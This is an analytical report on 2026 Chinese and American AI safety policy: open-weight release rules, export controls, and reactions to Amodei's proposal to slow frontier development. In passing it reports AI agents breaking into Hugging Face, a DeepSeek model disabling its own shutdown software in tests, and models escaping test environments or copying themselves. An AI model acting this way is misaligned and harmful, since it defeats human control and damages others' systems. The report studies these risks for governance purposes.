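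Moonshot intended the 9.5-point loss, saying it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so not all of the loss should count as a drawback of safety. But customers who defend software also lose some useful capability, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention.

The reduction was also modest. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. It looks more effective if we count failures, since it doubled the share of points the model missed from 9.5 to 19 percent. Either way, an attacker would do far better with K3.1 Pro than with the model before it.

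Any unintended loss of skill would show up in ordinary programming. Moonshot said the model retained its general coding skills, but neither The Indian Express nor The News International gives ordinary coding scores for both versions. K3.1 Pro compares well with other open models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that it beat Amazon's new model on two coding tests. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows it leading open-weight models on one independent index.

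These results make a large loss unlikely, but they couldn't reveal a loss of one or two points. Moonshot has both versions, so it could check for a loss that small by running the same coding tests on both, much as Shanghai AI Laboratory checked its manipulation-resistant models for lost capability.

### Releasing in stages and DeepSeek's three levels

Z.ai's precaution with GLM-5.3 was to release it in stages, AI Safety in China reported in September 2026. While access is limited, a developer can see how people misuse the model and fix it. The benefit depends on what the developer does before publishing the weights, because publication can't be undone. The developer loses business if customers go elsewhere instead of waiting, but staging need not make the model less capable.

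DeepSeek published a more general policy on 3 December 2026. It requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Evaluators compare each model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The comparison determines what DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights:

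| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

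Requiring tests without safeguards is sensible because that is the version of the model people will download. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases, and promises to state in each new model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. These disclosures would address part of the disclosure problem that SemiAnalysis found among Chinese developers. However, the levels depend on expert judgement, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models.

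The levels are also relative to other open models, so a model's level can change when a competitor releases a new one. Suppose a DeepSeek model is better at cyberattacks than any open rival, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot then openly releases a stronger one, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and can be released under standard procedures. This is partly reasonable, because attackers could already use Moonshot's model, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause on careless competitors.

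The strictest level, L3, may also rarely apply. If open models keep trailing closed ones by several months, most new DeepSeek models will fall into L1 or L2 even as their absolute abilities grow. The red-line analysis required at L2 will then matter more than the L3 rule.

### What Xi Jinping endorsed

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Newspapers including the Wall Street Journal took this as an endorsement of open AI models, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter by Alex Colville.

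Xi's wording was less specific than that. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the slogan "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan for AI, which predates today's language models. Colville notes that Xinhua used the same slogan in March 2026 for sharing chip designs. The slogan can therefore cover open-weight models without being a promise that Chinese companies will always publish their most capable ones. Xi then spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

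The speech still sent a signal. Two days later, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open, after keeping Qwen 3.7 closed. But nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

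Laboratory leaders nevertheless told the Asia Society that they faced no government pressure to close their models. The Asia Society suggests that the leaders may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed, or that the proposed restriction may have been narrower than a general move to closed weights. The last explanation best fits the government's October proposal.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that frontier models would need an export licence if they met any of several criteria, such as having at least two trillion parameters or ranking in the top ten on a leaderboard. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both meet the parameter threshold.

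The draft would ban the export of AI that is especially good at producing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. These abilities overlap with the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, but the draft would let companies develop and use such systems domestically.

China's planned AI export controls would exempt open-source technology that is already public. The government plans simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. AI Safety in China concluded that the controls would not end open release. They could still give officials more information, because companies must already register transfers of the listed technologies while the draft is under consideration. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and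 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the government is collecting data to decide what to license.

Safety is only part of the motive for China's draft export list. The Commerce Ministry cited possible attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, but the list also covers solar panels and gene therapy. ChinaTalk describes it as a way to gain leverage over countries that depend on Chinese technology.

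Moonshot announced its changes to K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared. It must have filtered the training data earlier, so the published draft can't have been the original reason for the changes. The filtering lowered one test score, but if the final rules ban exports of models with strong hacking abilities, removing those abilities could protect a company's revenue by helping it keep its foreign customers.

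### What might change Chinese policy

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will make China stop releasing model weights openly. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they write, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Officials therefore have other ways to stop a dissident from reaching large numbers of people with an uncensored model.

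A serious cyberattack could more plausibly lead China to restrict open release, especially if investigators traced it to a Chinese model. Webster compares the possible damage to China's reputation with the recriminations over Covid. A high score on a hacking test may not be enough, since China already faces capable foreign attackers, and an attacker needs expertise and computers as well as a model. A demonstration that AI can help develop a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Even then, officials might require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open release.

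Some Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, with their more advanced models, would probably encounter extraordinary dangers first, giving China time to block its next releases. This argument is reasonable if a danger appears soon after an American model's launch. But Chinese models trail by four to seven months, so a problem that takes eight months to emerge could already exist in weights that people have downloaded. An alarming incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, did not change the policy of open release, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

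Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also thinks a major security incident could reverse the government's position. Judging by China's response to Covid, she expects the government to close off access rather than share what happened. That would be especially harmful with open models, because people abroad would still be running copies and would need to know what had gone wrong.

Policy may change even without a disaster. The American legal publication Lawfare argues that neither government will want everyone to have a powerful AI hacking tool, and that open models could be that capable within months.

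Chinese companies could also close their best models for purely commercial reasons, as Webster thinks Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6. A start-up that obtained enough chips to serve its own customers would have less to gain from letting other companies host its models.

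## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change China's policy on open models, but it helped persuade Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, to call for slower development. He published his proposal on 12 September. The Chinese replies are some of the best evidence of what people in China object to when Western AI leaders warn of danger.

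### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Training and technical progress would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

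Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

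The plan has three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators such as METR nearly the same access as employees. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. Infobae points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does without slowing the company down.

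In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* describes a system of checkpoints. Before going further, for example, the developer of a model that could break out of most common test environments would have to show that the model had essentially no tendency to escape and take over large numbers of computers.

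The third step is negotiation with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. HK01 lists four levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest:

1. Ban plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release for cyberattack, biological and alignment risks.
3. Set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. Slow or pause frontier development worldwide, which Amodei considered unlikely in the near future.

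China would face restrictions well before it was offered the harder agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres, and prevent model theft. He also wanted to curb unauthorised distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers). He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

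The plan depends heavily on China because the American lead is small. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans alone took an extra year or two to reach critical capabilities, Chinese companies could get there first.

### Support and rejection in the United States

The idea already had support inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the request. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that, days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling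 responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei's main competitors endorsed the proposal within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI intended to admit independent evaluators too. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* also quotes Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it.

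President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September during a visit to Ireland. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". His wish to keep that lead is an example of the national trade-off. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

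The administration rejected only part of the plan. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had since advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators can work in a company without delaying its next model, so the administration could accept them and still refuse a slowdown.

### Who answered in China, and how

The foreign ministry avoided the question of speed. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and hostile competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to 世界新聞網. (The Chinese news site Guancha also quoted another spokesperson, Mao Ning, on attempts to smear China, but Mao had spoken on 11 September, the day before the essay appeared.)

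State media were much harsher. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aims were to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China Daily published an opinion article calling the essay a "self-serving bid for profit". Yet Global Times accepted that fast-moving AI had brought real dangers, including loss of control, and called them a problem for all humanity. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, Global Times objected to the three measures aimed at China: the chip restrictions, the action against distillation and the protection of model weights. It also argued that China supplies so much of the world's AI that a slowdown excluding it would be pointless.

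Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, took a more mixed view. According to 世界新聞網's summary, he thought the proposal reflected both a genuine rise in AI risk and continuing hostility to China. He reasoned that Chinese models were catching up quickly and cost less, so people would naturally suspect that a slowdown was also meant to hold back a competitor.

There is less public record of how Chinese companies responded to the proposal. The Trivium China Podcast listed replies from diplomats, state media and people connected with the Ministry of State Security, but none from an AI developer. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, later said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". Recursive self-improvement is the danger that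 worries Amodei most, but Tang's remark is not an endorsement of the plan.

Xiao Qian, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, connected Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the rhetoric "inappropriate, hostile, and groundless". Both comments come from *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, an article on the cryptocurrency site CoinGape that quotes them only briefly, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think. A governance centre at Fudan University described an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause together more matter-of-factly, noting its strict limitations.

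Some Chinese writers accepted the warning about AI but did not accept Amodei as the person to give it. In DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, the columnist She Zongming compares advanced AI to a secret manual in a martial-arts novel. Rival schools fight over the manual until a master wins it and locks it away. He can do this because everyone respects him, he does not make his living by selling the manual, and the other schools accept his judgement. She Zongming thinks that the fears about AI are well founded but that Amodei is not such a master.

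Rejecting this plan also does not mean rejecting every slowdown. Zeng Yi openly accepts slower development, and Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with stricter limits than Amodei's. None of those statements would have required China to fall further behind first.

### Testing the charges of profit and containment

The proposal firmly supports the charge of containment, because Amodei openly wanted a larger American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) also quotes him telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". But a larger lead could also serve safety if American companies used it up by slowing down.

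Suppose American models are nine months ahead and new restrictions delay Chinese companies by another nine months. The lead grows to 18 months. If American companies then spend nine months on safety work, their lead returns to nine months, and both countries reach any given level of AI nine months later than they would have. If American companies don't slow down, they keep the 18-month lead, and the restrictions only contain China. Chinese officials would have to trust American companies to slow down voluntarily while the US president opposed a slowdown.

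The order of the steps is therefore a serious weakness. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. China would at least gain something by agreeing to such a deal, whereas under Amodei's plan it would face the restrictions whether or not it agreed to slow down.

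The New Indian Express applies a mathematical model of a two-country race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says that Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents should therefore do more good than Amodei's essay suggests. The essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

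The speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei compared it with the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Without a way to check, each government would have good reason to suspect the other of cheating.

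Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also questions the premise that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why the United States could still control it.

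The charge of seeking profit is harder to judge because the measures would affect Anthropic differently. Curbing distillation would protect its sales even if nobody slowed down, which supports Xiao's suspicion. Slowing down alone would hurt Anthropic. The effect of a coordinated slowdown would fall somewhere in between, and Amodei wrote that it could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slowed down, each would keep its market position, and smaller competitors might struggle with the new rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut others out.

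American critics also raised the question of profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that banking supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have no such power. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which Anthropic filed for on 26 October.

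Altman may have given up little when OpenAI decided not to sell shares in 2026. He called a listing that year "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, but IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees only a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. Musk had a commercial connection to the proposal, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

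Better evidence of sincerity came in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including independent auditing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Amodei, no incident had forced the delay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a report hostile to the proposal, adds that the company paused new frontier releases until it was better at detecting misuse.

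Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the American lead, and probably a larger part of any lead Anthropic had over OpenAI or Google. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic was therefore accepting a commercial risk that its main competitors had not agreed to share. This also partly answers David Sacks, who had said that companies worried about their own models could slow down on their own.

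Anthropic's voluntary limit is much weaker than the one it wants Congress to impose. It bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, a company that waits 90 days does half the work it could have done in that time, and it needs 45 days at the new speed to catch up. After a 14-day wait, it needs only seven days.

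Neither charge accounts for the whole proposal. The delay is hard to explain as a way of making money, and the restrictions would help Anthropic whatever Amodei's motives were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

### The antitrust suit

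Some chatbot subscribers also suspected that a joint slowdown would help the companies at others' expense. On 18 September, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in an American court, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law generally treats an agreement to hold back products as harmful to customers, and the companies had few obvious ways to show that a slowdown agreement would be different.

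Amodei had expected the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss limits. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit makes the second step of Amodei's plan riskier even if the companies win, because their lawyers may advise them not to discuss the speed of development at all. Each company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but then it bears the commercial cost that coordination was supposed to remove.

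### Why the proposal met such scepticism in China

*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains the difference mainly by computing power and timing. It claims that Chinese political leaders and company founders don't talk about AI as a threat to human existence in the way that Altman has. Leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement and think it could soon take off. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe the decisive moment is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI. On this account, China has no reason to slow down for a crisis it doesn't expect soon, and good reason to try to catch up.

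The first premise holds better for leaders than for scientists. Most of the honoured experts in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey saw an existential risk, and Z.ai's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. The premises about computing power and timing are better supported. Moonshot was short of machines in July, and some Chinese engineers thought an existential threat was distant.

Chan's claim about policymakers is becoming less accurate. It fits CAICT's 2025 ranking of loss of control, but not TC260's latest warning about self-improving AI. Chan acknowledges some of this change, citing Xi's July remark about loss of control and a cyberspace official's more recent warning of "extreme loss of control".

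Chan also describes Chinese models as nearly as powerful as American ones. If so, self-improvement shouldn't be far behind in China. The two claims are compatible if automating AI research takes much more computing power than building a strong model, but nobody outside the laboratories can easily check that.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, by contrast, thinks China does take the risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. She thinks its dismissive replies hide how much regulation the government is already planning. China has also begun to argue that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and proof that the United States wants technological dominance.

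The replies to Amodei support much of this. Global Times conceded that AI could escape control but attacked the restrictions on China. TC260's latest framework, which appeared two days after the essay, and October's draft export controls also treat loss of control as a real danger. The evidence is stronger for Schaefer's claim about what China rejects than for her claim about how seriously it takes the danger, because a government could overstate its concern to make its refusal look principled, and China's compulsory tests deal mostly with content.

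If Chan is right, Chinese leaders would refuse even a slowdown that bound both countries equally, at least until the danger seemed closer, whereas Schaefer's explanation suggests they might consider it because it would not single out China. The United States has made no such offer, and China's response to Amodei's plan can't show which explanation is right because both predict that China would reject it.

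Others point to confidence in the state. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing might respond to an AI that nobody could stop by pulling the plug, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible. The Chinese government does have unusual powers to do this. But a shutdown in China would not stop copies of a Chinese open model running abroad. It might also fail within China, since a DeepSeek model disabled its own shutdown software in tests.

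A powerful, controlling state might just as easily be more cautious about AI. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a government so ready to suppress possible harms, even in video games, isn't already trying to slow AI research. Confidence in state control could explain this only if officials believed they could deal with a dangerous system after it appeared.

The article's summary also offers a cultural explanation, that Chinese people see AI as part of nature while Westerners imagine an apocalypse. This explanation has the weakest support. It fits the Beijing students' lack of worry about extinction, but a deep cultural difference should also have appeared in Zeng and Sun's survey and in the international survey that grouped researchers by where they studied. Neither survey found less fear of extinction among Chinese or Asian respondents.

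### What the governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The two countries planned a dialogue on AI, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed but which does not require either side to slow down. The hotline could matter if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because officials would need to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

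The presidents met again in November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should strengthen communication and keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, although Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

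These statements fall short of even the first level of Amodei's plan, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They are closer to Chan's September recommendation that each government acknowledge how the other sees the risks before arguing about a global slowdown. "Human control" is also easy to agree on when nobody specifies which humans would have it.

### Safety as something to compete over

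In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column of 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) found more reason for hope in companies than in the summits. She argued that it was becoming harder for Chinese AI companies to treat safety as a side issue, and that if the two countries insist on competing, there are worse contests than one to control AI. Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Alibaba had added safeguards to its latest flagship model while keeping the more powerful version closed.

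Thorbecke also saw pressure from the government and researchers. Chinese officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of human control were already present and measurable. She thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because machines that act on their own could threaten its rule. American companies also have a selfish reason, since investors will not want a product too dangerous to sell.

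Her argument resembles Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and its competitors then copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterwards. This kind of competition does not require a treaty, an antitrust waiver or trust between governments.

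It also has limits, as Thorbecke partly concedes when she says the recent trend probably won't be enough. Customers can reward a company for a long safety report or a reliable agent, but they are less likely to reward it for delaying a model they want to use. Most of the Chinese measures she lists concern testing, disclosure and safeguards. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest exception, because the company held back the weights of a finished model while it carried out security reviews.
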